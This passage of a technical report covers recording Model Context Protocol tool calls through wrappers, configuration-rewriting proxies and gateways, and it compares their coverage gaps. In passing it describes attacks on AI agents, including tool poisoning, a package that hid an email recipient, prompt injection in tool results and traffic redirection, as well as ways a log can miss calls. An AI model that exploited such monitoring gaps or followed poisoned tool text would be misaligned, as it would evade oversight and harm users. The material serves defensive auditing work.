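For example, the developer of the postmark-mcp package could have made it log every email correctly but leave out the hidden recipient. The log would have looked complete, and the server would have falsely appeared to work as advertised.

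Even an honest company may keep its server's log only briefly or refuse to share it. The log also covers only one server, so when tool poisoning involves two servers, neither log records the whole event.

The NSA guidance says that many MCP implementations "either omit logging entirely or record only minimal operational metadata". The agency gives no count and does not explain how it reached this conclusion. The claim is an expert judgement and cannot be used to estimate how many servers lack useful logs.

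### What the service behind the server can see

Many tool servers pass requests on to another service, such as an email provider or a cloud database. The tool server's author doesn't control that service's log, which is why email logs could expose the postmark-mcp attack.

Such a log is less useful for identifying who made a request. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* that the service behind an MCP server authenticates the server but has no information about the agent that started the request. If five agents share one server and one credential, their requests can look identical in the service's log. Even if the server uses one person's credential, the log may not distinguish that person's own actions from an agent's.

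Huang and colleagues studied a related server flaw they call *caller identity confusion*, in which a server accepts a call without establishing which caller sent it. Some servers never check authorization. Many check once, store the permission and reuse it for every later call, whoever sends it. Fewer tie the permission to one caller and require authorization again when a different one appears.

The researchers built a program called MCPAuthChecker to find the flaw. It first locates where in a server's code a `tools/call` request starts a real operation. It then follows each path from there to a sensitive resource, such as a file or a system command, and looks for a check that applies to the current call. Reading the code is not always enough, because the server may be relying on permission that someone else obtained earlier. In unclear cases, the program sends a controlled call and observes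 whether it succeeds.

Of 6,137 servers, 2,846 (46.4%) had missing, cached or reused authorization. The figure was 52% among servers meant for developers, which often offer powerful tools. The researchers also examined 87 MCP projects, each with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, and found that eight had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. Other people had already reported two of the eight.

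The 46.4% may include servers that are not exploitable. The researchers assume an attacker who can send calls to the server over a network after a legitimate user has authorized it. Reusing a stored permission may be harmless on a stdio server that only one person's host can reach. The study measured authorization rather than logging, but a server that never establishes who is calling cannot reliably log the caller's identity or pass it on to the service behind it.

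Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, each request includes the application's name, but this helps only a little because the name does not identify a user. A client-side record can add the user, the machine and the agent session. To connect that record to the service's log, an investigator needs a shared trace identifier or has to match entries by time and content.

### Why the MCP Inspector does not fill the gap

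The MCP project provides the MCP Inspector for examining servers. A developer can use it to list a server's tools, call them by hand and read the messages exchanged.

The Inspector acts as a client. It starts its own copy of a stdio server or makes its own connection to a remote one. The agent's host uses a different client with a separate connection, so the Inspector displays only the calls that the developer makes through it and cannot show what an agent sent to the same server.

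It is still useful for reading tool definitions before connecting a server to a host, although the host may later receive different ones.

### What OWASP and the NSA recommend

Both bodies treat missing logs as a security weakness in itself. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes "Lack of Audit and Telemetry" (*MCP08:2025*) as the eighth entry in its list for MCP. OWASP tells organisations to record every tool call in a structured format, with the time, agent, session, tool, parameters, response summary and, where applicable, user. It also asks them to protect the log against tampering and send it to a central monitoring system.

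OWASP illustrates the risk with four invented scenarios. In one, a compromised healthcare agent exports small amounts of patient data through legitimate tool calls, and nobody notices for months because detailed logging is off. The entry cites no incidents or measurements, and its reference list contains only the placeholder "abc". OWASP's list of risks is still a beta, according to *OWASP Has Mapped MCP Risk. Enterprises Still Have to Govern It* (2026) by Obot, a company that sells an MCP gateway.

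The NSA's guidance, published on May 20, 2026, recommends logging all tool and model invocations with their exact parameters and the identities involved, plus cryptographic hashes of the results where feasible. A hash is a short value computed from data. An investigator can use it to confirm that a saved result is the original, but can't use it to recover the result if nobody kept a copy.

The guidance addresses the November 2025 version of MCP, as Obot points out, so its remarks about sessions partly describe an arrangement that the July revision removed. Its logging advice still applies because the new version also leaves audit logs to implementers. Neither document requires the log to be separate from the host's, so a host that recorded all these fields and exported them safely could satisfy both.

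### How many organisations have adequate records?

Vendors' surveys are the usual source for how much companies can see of what their agents do, and the headline figures can mislead. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that only 21% of respondents to a survey by Akto, which sells security software for AI agents, had complete visibility across their agents' behaviour, permissions, tool use or data access. In Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025), based on more than 100 security leaders and architects, 21% is the share of organisations with a complete, up-to-date inventory of their agents and MCP connections. An inventory doesn't record what any agent did, so a company could have one without records of its agents' actions, or the reverse.

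A survey by the security company Token Security and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives reason to doubt such answers altogether. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in April that 82% of the organisations surveyed had AI agents they had not known about. Yet 68% said they had high visibility into their agents, according to the alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026). If both questions went to the same respondents, at least half of them gave both answers. Neither survey measured whether an organisation could reconstruct a particular tool call, which would be more useful to know.

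### What the law requires

Legal duties to keep records usually depend on what an agent is used for, not on whether it uses MCP. The most direct example is Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. An ordinary coding assistant would generally not count as high-risk.

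The Act also requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 does not mention tool calls, but a log that omits them would be a poor way to monitor a recruitment agent that rejects applicants by calling a tool.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so the start date needs checking before anyone relies on it.

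OWASP also lists the GDPR, PCI DSS and ISO 27001 as frameworks that require activity and access logs. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to document and secure their processing of personal data, but it does not prescribe a log of every tool call. PCI DSS is a set of contractual rules for businesses that handle payment cards, and according to OWASP it requires them to keep logs for at least one year. ISO 27001 is a security standard that organisations adopt by choice or because a customer insists. None of the three requires a second log if the host's records already meet its requirements.

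### When a separate log is not worth it

A separate log costs money to store and takes staff time to maintain. It also creates another copy of whatever passes through the tools, which may include private emails, medical details or passwords. If the log holds personal data, the GDPR applies to it too.

The logging software can itself be a security weakness. The NSA says security proxies designed for MCP are limited and still maturing, and advises caution when they handle sensitive data. Its guidance also describes a flaw in the MCP Inspector, fixed in version 0.14.1, that let attackers run commands remotely. The Inspector is a tool for examining servers, not a logging proxy, but the flaw shows that such a tool can expose the machine it runs on.

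These objections are convincing for an organisation that uses one host, if that host saves every call and result in full, including those of subagents, and promptly copies its records to a place where the agent cannot change them. A second log of the same messages would add little, and exporting the host's records is likely to be cheaper and safer than putting new software between client and server. The case for a separate log is also weak if the organisation uses only servers that it wrote itself or that search public documents.

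The case for a separate log is stronger when people in one organisation use several hosts with different transcript formats, or when a host's records are incomplete or hard to export. It is stronger still if third-party servers can read private data, send messages or alter files, because the organisation may later have to establish exactly what it sent them. None of the studies above compares investigations with and without a separate log, so the size of the benefit is unknown. OWASP recommends regular drills in reconstructing events from existing logs, and an organisation could run one on its host transcripts before paying for anything else.

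## How does wrapping a server's launch command capture its tool calls?

A host starts a stdio server by running the launch command in its configuration file. Wrapping changes that command so that the host starts a recording program instead. This program, the wrapper, starts the real server and passes messages between it and the host. This works with servers written in any programming language and requires no changes to the host's or server's code.

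Stdio messages pass between two processes on one machine, so network monitoring can't record them. The MCP Inspector can't record them either, because it opens its own connection.

### The configuration entry before and after

A well-documented wrapper is mcpsnoop (2026), a free program for debugging MCP servers. (A separate project with a similar purpose has almost the same name, mcp-snoop.) Suppose a host starts a server with the command `node build/index.js`:

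```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "my-server": {
      "command": "node",
      "args": ["build/index.js"]
    }
  }
}
```

To wrap the server, the user puts mcpsnoop in front of the old command:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "my-server": {
      "command": "mcpsnoop",
      "args": ["--", "node", "build/index.js"]
    }
  }
}
```

The two hyphens separate mcpsnoop's own options from the command it should run. When the user next opens a session, the host starts mcpsnoop as a child process, and mcpsnoop starts the server as its own child process.

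To send the otter search, the client writes one line to mcpsnoop's standard input. mcpsnoop writes the same bytes to the server's standard input and keeps a copy. It copies and forwards the server's reply in the same way, and also copies anything the server writes to its error channel. Java programmers can do something similar inside a server they control. Ramaswamy (2025), in *Logging MCP Protocol When Using stdio, Part I*, compares the technique to the Unix command `tee`, which sends one stream of text to two places.

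Each copy goes to a log file on disk and to a viewer that the user can open in a second terminal. Each session has its own log file, which the user can still read the next day. The log also includes tool definitions, because the server's reply to `tools/list` goes through the same channel. If the client reuses a saved tool list, the definitions may be in an earlier session's file.

### Keeping the messages intact

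MCP puts each stdio message on its own line, so a wrapper can find where a message ends without interpreting it. A wrapper that only copies messages can therefore forward those from protocol versions newer than its developer planned for, although its viewer may not interpret them properly. For example, the first release of mcpsnoop, from June 2026, had a screen for the capabilities that the client and server agreed on in the opening handshake, but MCP dropped that handshake a month later.

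The Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows a server to write only valid MCP messages to standard output. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) cites a server from the software company CircleCI that printed ordinary command output there and disrupted the exchange with the client. A wrapper that printed its log to standard output would cause the same fault, so mcpsnoop sends its copies of the messages to a separate viewer.

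The wrapper adds little delay. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, measured 0.47 milliseconds per call for their own experimental wrapper, which also checks each call's arguments against a policy. A more important design choice is whether the wrapper delays the agent or drops records when it can't write its log fast enough. Losing a few records is tolerable in a debugging session, but a log meant for investigations should at least show that records are missing.

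### Matching requests with replies

Replies can arrive in a different order from the requests, so a plain list of messages is hard to follow. A wrapper can use the JSON-RPC `id` to join a request and its reply into one record, then subtract the times to get a duration. For the otter search, a record with the fields that MCP Flight Recorder, another wrapper, uses might look like this (the values are invented):

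```json
{
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "toolName": "search",
  "startedAt": "2026-11-20T09:14:02.310Z",
  "endedAt": "2026-11-20T09:14:02.352Z",
  "durationMs": 42,
  "params": { "name": "search", "arguments": { "q": "otters" } },
  "result": {
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "2 articles: ..." }],
    "isError": false
  },
  "error": null
}
```

The 42 milliseconds include any time the server spent waiting for another company's service. They exclude the time the model took to write the call and the time the user took to approve it, because both happen before the request reaches the wrapper.

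mcpsnoop marks a request without a reply as pending and shows a running timer. The tool may be slow or stuck, or the client may have cancelled the call. After a cancellation, the server must not reply, and the log would contain the cancellation notice.

If the server has crashed, its unanswered requests are lost. The client should restart the server and can send the requests again. The log doesn't show whether the first attempt had any effect. If the tool sends email, for example, the recipient may get two copies.

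Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, built a wrapper that sorts finished calls into four outcomes:

| What the wrapper observes | Recorded as executed? | Recorded as successful? |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary result | Yes | Yes |
| A result with `isError` set to true | Yes | No |
| A standard JSON-RPC error for a faulty request | No | No |
| The server stops before it replies | Yes | No |

Maxwell produced each outcome ten times with live servers, and the wrapper sorted all 40 calls as intended. Still, these labels are partly guesses. If a server crashes, the wrapper records the call as executed to be cautious, though the server may have stopped before doing anything. The wrapper also relies on the server's own report that a call succeeded, and Maxwell states that the wrapper offers no defence against a malicious server that falsely reports success.

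### Wrappers that do more than copy

Some wrappers connect to the real server as a client and present themselves to the host as a server, so they read every message and write a new one instead of passing the bytes through. mcp-auditor, from Algovate, does this to keep a log. Such a log contains whatever its programmer chose to extract. The sample entries in mcp-auditor's default format give the time, tool name, arguments and result but no request `id`, so a reader could have trouble separating two overlapping calls to the same tool. When an agent reads stored data from a server, the sample entry gives only the number and type of items returned. An alternative format keeps the JSON-RPC messages with their `id`s.

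A wrapper in this position can also change or stop messages. Wazuh's *Agentic / MCP proxy* describes one that can remove passwords and other secrets from a call's arguments before they reach a third-party server. The wrapper can also scan results for prompt injection and replace any suspicious result with a short notice to the model.

If the wrapper changes messages, the server may receive different arguments from the ones the model wrote, and the model may read a different result from the one the server returned. A log that holds only one version of each message needs to show whether it was recorded before or after the change.

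### Trail of Bits' mcp-context-protector

Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) announced the beta release of mcp-context-protector, a wrapper that keeps unapproved tool definitions from reaching the model. The security company chose a wrapper because a wrapper can check the definitions each time the host connects, while a scan at installation would miss hostile text that arrives in a later update.

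The wrapper pins tool definitions using a principle called trust on first use. It blocks all of a new server's tools and withholds their definitions from the host. The user runs a separate command to read the server's general instructions, its tool descriptions and the arguments each tool accepts. If the user approves them, the wrapper saves a copy, and the server works normally after the user restarts the host.

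On later connections, the wrapper compares the current definitions with the saved ones, ignoring differences in order. It blocks any new or changed tool and hides that tool's definition from the model until the user has reviewed it. If the server's general instructions change, the wrapper blocks the whole server. The wrapper's documentation, Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector*, describes a stricter rule in which any difference blocks calls until the user approves the new version.

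The wrapper also compares definitions when the server sends notice of a change during a session. Under the July 2026 revision, servers send these notices only to clients that subscribe to them (Model Context Protocol, 2026, change list). A wrapper that relies on the notices therefore has to subscribe, but this requirement isn't in the documentation.

Users can also have a separate detection program, such as Meta's LlamaFirewall, scan every tool result. If the program finds an apparent prompt injection, the wrapper quarantines the result and sends the host an explanation. If the user reads the result and marks it as safe, the model can retrieve it through an extra tool that the wrapper provides.

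mcp-context-protector is not a general call log. It saves approved definitions and quarantined results, but its documented features don't include a record of every call. An organisation that wants both would need a second program. mbgsec's *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), a short response that reuses the announcement's title, doubts that developers will put up with this. It argues that chaining several intermediaries isn't practical, so developers will choose one that also provides tracing and other conveniences. Nothing in the stdio transport prevents one wrapper from starting another, but each extra layer is one more program to configure and one more that can fail.

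The tool is still available. In July 2026, Trail of Bits recommended it on its MCP security page, *Model Context Protocol*, and listed the same main functions as in the 2025 announcement.

### How often pinning asks for approval

Pinning creates work whenever a server changes, and Trail of Bits warns that people who see too many approval requests may miss a dangerous one or turn the protection off. To estimate how many requests there might be, Ameur and colleagues installed 604 releases of 39 public stdio servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and compared successive releases. Pinning whole definitions would have required 2,004 new approvals of existing tools, and the releases also added 907 new tools to review.

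The number of re-approvals depended heavily on the server. Official reference servers needed 109 over 337 updates, or about one for every three updates. Popular third-party servers needed 1,895 over 228 updates, or about eight per update. These counts are per tool, so a wrapper that presents all of a server's changes together would interrupt the user less often, but the user would still have just as much to read. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that in a separate collection, the latest versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

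Some of these changes deserve a person's attention. One update to Desktop Commander, a server that lets agents run commands on a computer, added an argument to the command tool for choosing the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but if a user had approved the tool with safety rules written for one shell, those rules might not restrict commands in another. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that asks for approval again when a tool starts accepting more kinds of input, though they couldn't determine this for two of them.

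They propose asking for re-approval only when a change lets the model supply new values. Under this rule, the same updates needed 645 re-approvals, compared with 1,197 for pinning every input schema exactly. The rule ignores tool descriptions, where much tool poisoning occurs, so the comparison with 2,004 is less favourable than it looks. Of those 2,004, 807 came from changes that left the input schema alone, and someone worried about poisoned descriptions still has to review them. For servers that change often, Trail of Bits recommends that an organisation's security engineers do this review centrally.

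### What pinning can't detect

Trust on first use does not protect a user who approves a definition that is already malicious. Kraishan found that the registry has no official copy of the definition to compare it with.

A legitimate update can change a server's behaviour without changing its definitions, as the postmark-mcp attack did. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes two releases of the official Git server that have matching definitions but can handle the same call differently in ways that affect security.

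In the paper's GitHub example, an agent asks GitHub's server to create a repository and gives only a name. Version 1.3.0 makes the repository public, while version 1.4.0 makes it private. Pinning would catch this change because the tool's definition changed too. But the two calls would look identical in a log, so a reader would need to know which version of the server was running. Servers that follow the July 2026 revision should identify themselves in every result, and a wrapper can record this information, although a server could misreport its identity.

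### A wrapper is not a sandbox

The documentation for mcpsnoop advises users to wrap only servers they trust and to run untrusted ones in a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. A wrapped server still runs with the user's permissions, and it can use files and the network directly, without going through the wrapper.

mcp-context-protector also has to connect to a new server to show the user its definitions, and for a stdio server this means running it. The tool blocks the server's text from reaching the model, but the server's code has already run on the computer by the time the user reads the definitions.

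mcpsnoop can also replay a recorded call against a fresh copy of the server. This helps a developer reproduce a fault, but the replayed call is a real one. If the tool deletes a record or sends a message, it may do so again.

### Gaps in coverage

Trail of Bits acknowledges that mcp-context-protector can't judge whether a call matches what the user wanted, because a wrapper has no access to the conversation. An investigator who has only the wrapper's log can't judge this either.

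The wrapper also records only calls to the server it wraps. As Maxwell points out, the record is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, such as a built-in tool for running commands or fetching web pages. Most coding assistants have such tools, so their users need another way to log those actions.

Remote servers have no launch command to wrap. For these, mcp-context-protector runs as a local stdio server that forwards messages to the remote address. mcpsnoop has a separate mode in which the user starts it as a local web service and points the host to it. In that mode it doesn't record HTTP headers, according to mcp.directory's *How to Debug an MCP Server (2026 Guide)* (2026). This keeps access tokens in the headers out of the log, but if the server rejects a login before it reads the MCP message, the log doesn't show why.

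Hosts can also disrupt the wrapped command. Claude Desktop starts servers with a shortened list of folders to search for programs, so Trail of Bits recommends giving the full path to the program that launches its wrapper. When Trail of Bits wrote its instructions, Cursor joined a command's arguments into one string, which could make the wrapper mistake the server's options for its own. Trail of Bits therefore added a second way to write the command.

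Once the entry is correct, the wrapper starts whenever the host does. Trail of Bits calls this "set it and forget it" and contrasts it with mcp-scan, another security tool, whose proxy mode users had to launch separately. But each entry covers only one server in one host, so a developer who uses five servers in each of three hosts has to change fifteen entries. Calls to a server added later go unrecorded until someone wraps that server too.

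## What changes when a tool rewrites the client's configuration instead?

Wrapping a server also means changing its configuration entry, usually by hand and one server at a time. A configuration-rewriting tool finds the configuration files itself and edits many entries in a single run. With both methods, the host sends its messages through an intermediary that copies them, so the logs can hold much the same information. The methods differ in how many servers they cover, how long the change lasts and what happens when the logging program stops.

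Automatic rewriting is attractive mainly because many developers use several hosts. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding programs. To wrap every server by hand for a single afternoon, a developer would have to change every entry in each host's configuration and then change it back.

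### How mcp-scan's proxy works

The clearest published example is the proxy mode of mcp-scan, a security scanner from the company Invariant Labs. The scanner's main job is to check tool definitions for poisoning, but its `proxy` command records live traffic. Invariant Labs' *Proxying with mcp-scan proxy* and the package page for *mcp-scan* describe these steps:

1. The user runs one command in a terminal. The program finds the configuration files of all the hosts it supports, unless the user names a single file.
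2. The program edits the entries so that calls go through Invariant Gateway, an intermediary that runs on the same machine.
3. The user restarts any host that needs it.
4. While the command keeps running, the gateway passes on each call and result, and the program prints them in the terminal.
5. When the command exits, the program removes the gateway from the entries.

Users can easily forget to restart the host after its configuration changes. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, installed four hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) and found that a changed entry can take effect when the user restarts the host or switches the server off and on again, or when the host notices that the file has changed. Until then, the host keeps using its old, direct connection, and its calls don't appear in the terminal. The terminal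 is also empty when an agent isn't calling any tools, so it is worth making a test call in each host before relying on the log.

#### What the output looks like

Invariant Labs' sample comes from a VS Code session with a server that searches arXiv, an online archive of research papers. In the first of its two exchanges, the client requests the tool list, and the log contains the start of the reply, including the description and input schema of a tool called `search_papers`. In the second, the agent uses that tool to look for up to ten papers about LMQL, a query language for language models. The server returns ten results, the first of which is about a different subject.

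The header for each message gives the host, the user's account and machine, the server, the method or tool, and a call number such as `call_3` that links the request to its result. A wrapper around one server might not record all of this, but a log that covers several hosts has to identify which one made each call.

The sample is also limited as evidence because it has no timestamps and cuts long results short. It uses the compact format, but a fuller format prints complete calls and outputs. The documentation describes output to the terminal but no log file, so a user who wants to keep the record has to save it separately.

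After the search result, the sample shows a warning that the tool's output contained personal information in 124 places. The output was a list of published papers, so many of these were probably authors' names. The warning comes from the proxy's guardrails, which are rules for checking calls and results. Users can write their own rules for each host and server, and a rule can block a message as well as log it. These checks run entirely on the user's machine, but the scanning mode sends tool names and descriptions to Invariant Labs.

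### The successor has no proxy mode

mcp-scan is now Snyk Agent Scan. Homebrew's *snyk-agent-scan*, a listing in a package manager for macOS and Linux, gives mcp-scan as the program's former name. The listing still has a summary that mentions logging MCP connections, but the program's own documentation doesn't offer this.

The security company Snyk lists three commands for version 0.5.0 of Agent Scan, `scan`, `inspect` and `help`. The program's README had the same three in May 2026, and Snyk states there that Agent Scan doesn't store or log the contents or results of tool calls. Agent Scan also has a background mode that scans a company's machines at regular intervals and reports to a central service. A security team can use this to see which servers people have installed, but not what agents did with them. Snyk's runtime controls are in a separate product, Evo Agent Guard, which Snyk has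 connected to Cursor's hooks.

Agent Scan still finds and reads the same kinds of configuration file. But it has to run the launch command in a stdio server's entry to get the server's tool definitions, so it asks the user for permission before starting each server. Snyk recommends scanning untrusted configurations in a container or virtual machine.

The package page for mcp-scan version 0.3.37 still documents the proxy, so anyone who wants it would apparently have to use an old release. That release predates the July 2026 revision of MCP, so its gateway may not handle the new messages properly. The proxy is still a useful example of how rewriting works, but a poor choice for a log that has to last for years.

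### Finding the files

A program can only rewrite the entries it finds. Canale and Soulis give the locations that several well-known hosts use on Windows:

| Host | Configuration file |
|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | `%APPDATA%\Claude\claude_desktop_config.json` |
| Claude Code | `~/.claude.json` |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | `~/.codex/config.toml` |
| VS Code and GitHub Copilot | `mcp.json` files |
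| Cursor | `~/.cursor/mcp.json` |

`~` stands for the user's home folder, and `%APPDATA%` stands for a folder where Windows programs keep their settings. Codex uses TOML, a different text format from the JSON in the other files.

Canale and Soulis collected these locations for Agent Detector, an open-source program that looks for AI agents a company's IT department hasn't approved. It reads configuration files as one kind of evidence and never changes them. Its catalogue covers 39 tools, but it checks only the files in a user's profile. Many hosts also read a configuration file inside a project's folder, such as `.mcp.json` or `.vscode/mcp.json`, and Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the detector misses servers declared there.

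A rewriting program with a similar list would have the same gap. The gap would be hard to close because project folders can be almost anywhere on the disk and new ones arrive constantly. Check Point Research observed in 2025 that Cursor checks a project's `.cursor` folder for MCP files every time someone opens the project. A developer who downloads a colleague's project can therefore gain a new server after the rewriting program has finished its search.

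Editing project files is risky because teams often share them through version control. A developer could accidentally send the edited version to colleagues who don't have the gateway, and their hosts would then try to connect through the missing gateway.

Permissions also limit the search. A standard Windows account can read only its own profile, so Agent Detector runs as SYSTEM, a highly privileged built-in account, to search every user's profile. It still misses agents inside WSL 2, which runs Linux within Windows. The paper's test used 12 synthetic agents on one workstation, which is far too little to estimate how many servers real developers declare per project, so the size of the gap is unknown.

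A list of locations also goes out of date. Canale and Soulis call this the main maintenance risk for a detector that relies on a catalogue. Their example is a missing range of network addresses, but a host that moves its configuration file in an update would cause the same problem.

#### Hosts without a known file

Searching the disk by file name doesn't solve the problem either. Majeed and colleagues found that only 30.7% of the open-source hosts that keep their server list in a file call it `mcp.json`. A broader search for any name containing "mcp" would find the file for 69.1% of them.

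Another 14.8% of hosts keep the list of servers only in a database, which may be inside the browser. A program that edits files can't redirect these servers. A further 8.8% use both, typically with a file for each project's servers and a database for those the user adds. For these hosts, rewriting the file would capture the project's servers but miss the user's own.

These percentages weight obscure and popular hosts equally. The hosts in the table above all use files, so a short list of known locations may well cover most of the servers on an ordinary developer's machine. This may not hold for an organisation that builds its own hosts.

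### Rules for editing other programs' settings

A program that edits another program's configuration can break that program, and the user may not know why. Wazuh's *Local proxy & autoconfig* gives four rules for avoiding this. The page documents Lumen, a program that monitors AI use on a computer. Lumen's `autoconfig` command changes settings in other software so that prompts and replies pass through Lumen on their way to and from the model.

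Lumen keeps a backup next to every file it changes. If a JSON file has a syntax error, Lumen leaves it unchanged, names it in an error message and continues with the others. It treats comments and trailing commas as errors, although some programs accept them and the example configuration in mcp-scan's documentation has a trailing comma. This strictness is safer, but users have to read the error messages to find out which files Lumen skipped.

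Lumen's changes must also be reversible, and a `revert` command restores the files. Reverting is harder if something else has edited a file since the backup. Restoring the old copy would delete any server the user had added since then, whereas removing only Lumen's edits would keep it. Hosts may write to these files too. In June 2026 a developer reported on Apple's forum, in a post titled *Xcode 27 disabling MCP server after startup*, that Xcode, Apple's programming environment, appeared to have changed a server's entry from enabled to disabled. This is one person's account, and the cause is unclear.

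The third rule is not to override an existing redirect unless the user forces the change. If a setting already points to a company's gateway, Lumen reports a conflict and skips it. Such a rule for MCP entries would matter a great deal to an audit, because a second logging program could otherwise divert calls away from the log the company relies on.

Finally, Lumen's redirection must *fail open*, meaning AI tools keep working if Lumen stops, crashes or disappears from the machine. `autoconfig` checks that Lumen's proxy is responding before it redirects anything.

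None of these rules covers a crash during an edit, which could leave a half-written file. Hatch, which manages MCP configuration across hosts, uses timestamped backups and atomic file operations. An atomic operation prepares the complete new file, then swaps it for the old one in a single step, so an interruption leaves either the old version or the new one intact.

#### MCP entries are an exception

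Lumen doesn't apply these edits to MCP servers. It reports the entries it finds and prints a command for wrapping each server, which the user can choose to run. Lumen records MCP calls and results at the intermediary only for servers wrapped this way.

The user has to specifically ask before Lumen uses the JSON settings of Claude Code and Zed, a code editor, to redirect their traffic. Wazuh doesn't explain this exception, but the rule about failing open suggests a reason. In a terminal's startup file, Lumen can insert a short check that redirects traffic only if its proxy is running. A JSON setting can't make that check. An MCP entry has the same limitation. If someone deletes the wrapper that the entry starts, the host can't fall back to the original server.

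### What failing open costs an audit

Failing open is the better choice for a developer, who doesn't want to lose a day's work because a logging program has crashed. But it also lets the agent keep calling tools without leaving a record. If the log has no entries for Tuesday afternoon, an investigator can't tell whether the agent was idle or the logger was down.

A second record of when the logger was working can narrow this uncertainty. Lumen keeps a similar record for its own redirects. Every hour, a job in each user's session reports which tools send their traffic through Lumen, and the central console turns these reports into a coverage figure. Hourly reports can miss a short interruption, though, and the reporting itself can break. On Linux machines first installed with versions 2.1 to 2.5, the installer created the job but never enabled it. Reported coverage on these machines drops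 to 0% a week after anyone last runs an `autoconfig` command, even if the redirects are still working, so the error understates coverage.

The alternative is to *fail closed*, so that a tool stops working if its calls can't be logged. A wrapped stdio server already does this to some extent, because the host can reach the server only through the wrapper. If the wrapper crashes or is missing, the agent can't use the server. An organisation might accept this for a server that can send payments or delete customer records, but find it excessive for one that searches public documentation.

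mcp-scan's proxy fails open when it exits normally, because it takes its gateway out of the entries. The documentation doesn't cover a crash or a sudden loss of power. The program might then have no chance to clean up, and the entries could still point to the gateway when the machine restarts. Depending on how the gateway works, the servers could be unavailable or could keep running through a gateway whose output nobody is reading. Anyone who uses the proxy should therefore keep copies of the original files and check them after an abnormal exit.

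### Who can change the entries

Most of these files belong to the user. When an administrator runs Lumen for another user, Lumen still makes its changes with that user's permissions so that the files stay theirs. Because users own these files, they can undo the changes at any time, and so can any program that runs with their permissions, including the agent and its stdio servers.

Attackers can exploit the same access. Canale and Soulis note that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, lists modifying an agent's configuration. Mitiga, a security company, warns in *Stealing MCP Tokens in Claude Code* (2026) that malware can redirect MCP traffic by changing these entries while the remote service's logs still look normal. It advises defenders to watch for changes to Claude Code's configuration.

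Temporary rewriting makes this monitoring harder. mcp-scan changes the configuration when its proxy starts and again when it stops, and these changes look much like the ones defenders should worry about. A permanent wrapper causes one expected change, so any later change is worth checking.

### Comparing the two methods

The table compares wrapping by hand with mcp-scan's proxy and gives the basis for each cell. Very few of the entries rest on tests. Li and Gao observed how real hosts pick up changes, and Majeed and colleagues analysed where hosts keep their server lists, but neither study tested a logging program. The other entries come from the tools' documentation or from reasoning about how the tools work.

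| | Wrapping by hand | Rewriting with mcp-scan's proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Setup effort | One edit for each server in each host (documentation) | One command (documentation), plus a restart for hosts that don't notice the change (documentation, and observation of four hosts) |
| Servers covered | Stdio servers whose entries someone has edited; remote servers need a different arrangement (documentation) | Servers in the files of supported hosts (documentation); not those in the databases that some hosts use (inferred from code analysis of 1,687 hosts) |
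| Persistence | Until someone edits the entry again (documentation) | Until the command exits (documentation) |
| After the logger crashes | That server's tools are unavailable until the wrapper runs again (inferred) | Unknown; the documentation covers only a normal exit |
| Servers added later | Unrecorded until someone wraps them (inferred) | Probably unrecorded until the next run (inferred) |
| Who holds edit rights | The user, and programs running as the user (inferred from where the files are) | The same (inferred from where the files are) |

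Rewriting the configuration suits a short investigation. A developer who has just noticed odd behaviour might want to see everything the servers on one machine are doing, and a gap in the record an hour later wouldn't matter. Rewriting also suits people who don't know which servers they have, because the program searches for them.

Wrapping is better for keeping a lasting record of calls to a few servers that can do serious damage, because nobody has to remember to start the wrapper. Editing entries by hand is manageable for three or four servers, but it becomes a burden across a whole company.

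Some programs combine the two methods by automatically inserting a wrapper that stays in place. The source code of *mcp-rtk*, another MCP server wrapper, includes functions that add its wrapper to existing entries and remove it, with support for three configuration formats. Trail of Bits lists assisted editing of `mcp.json` files among the features of mcp-context-protector. A company could use this approach to cover many machines without anyone having to keep a command running. It would still have to repeat the search regularly to catch new servers and find another way to record remote services and hosts that don't use configuration files.

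## What can gateways, client hooks and server code record?

Wrapping and configuration rewriting both start from the entries on each user's machine. An organisation can also record tool calls in a gateway that many clients share, in a hook inside the host, or in the tool server's own code. These records differ in who controls them and in whether they identify the person or agent behind a call.

### Kinds of gateway

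A gateway receives MCP requests from clients, passes them to the right servers and returns the replies. If a company runs it on a separate machine, the log is in one place and the agents can't easily alter it. But some gateway designs can record much less than others.

*Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols* (Gaikwad, 2026) proposes a classification. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is dated August 13, 2026, and expires in February 2027. Gaikwad is its only author and also develops yamp, a research gateway built to the draft's rules.

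The draft classifies intermediaries along three axes:

- **Protocol awareness:** whether the intermediary interprets MCP messages or only carries them.
- **Deployment position:** whether the operator of the client, the server or the network runs it.
- **Client visibility:** whether someone has configured the client to use it, or it works without the client's knowledge.

The draft derives seven modes from these axes, and four of the modes matter most for logging. The last column of this table follows from the draft's definitions.

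| Mode | Who runs it | How requests reach it | What it can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | The client's operator | The client's configuration points to it | Messages to one server, copied without interpretation |
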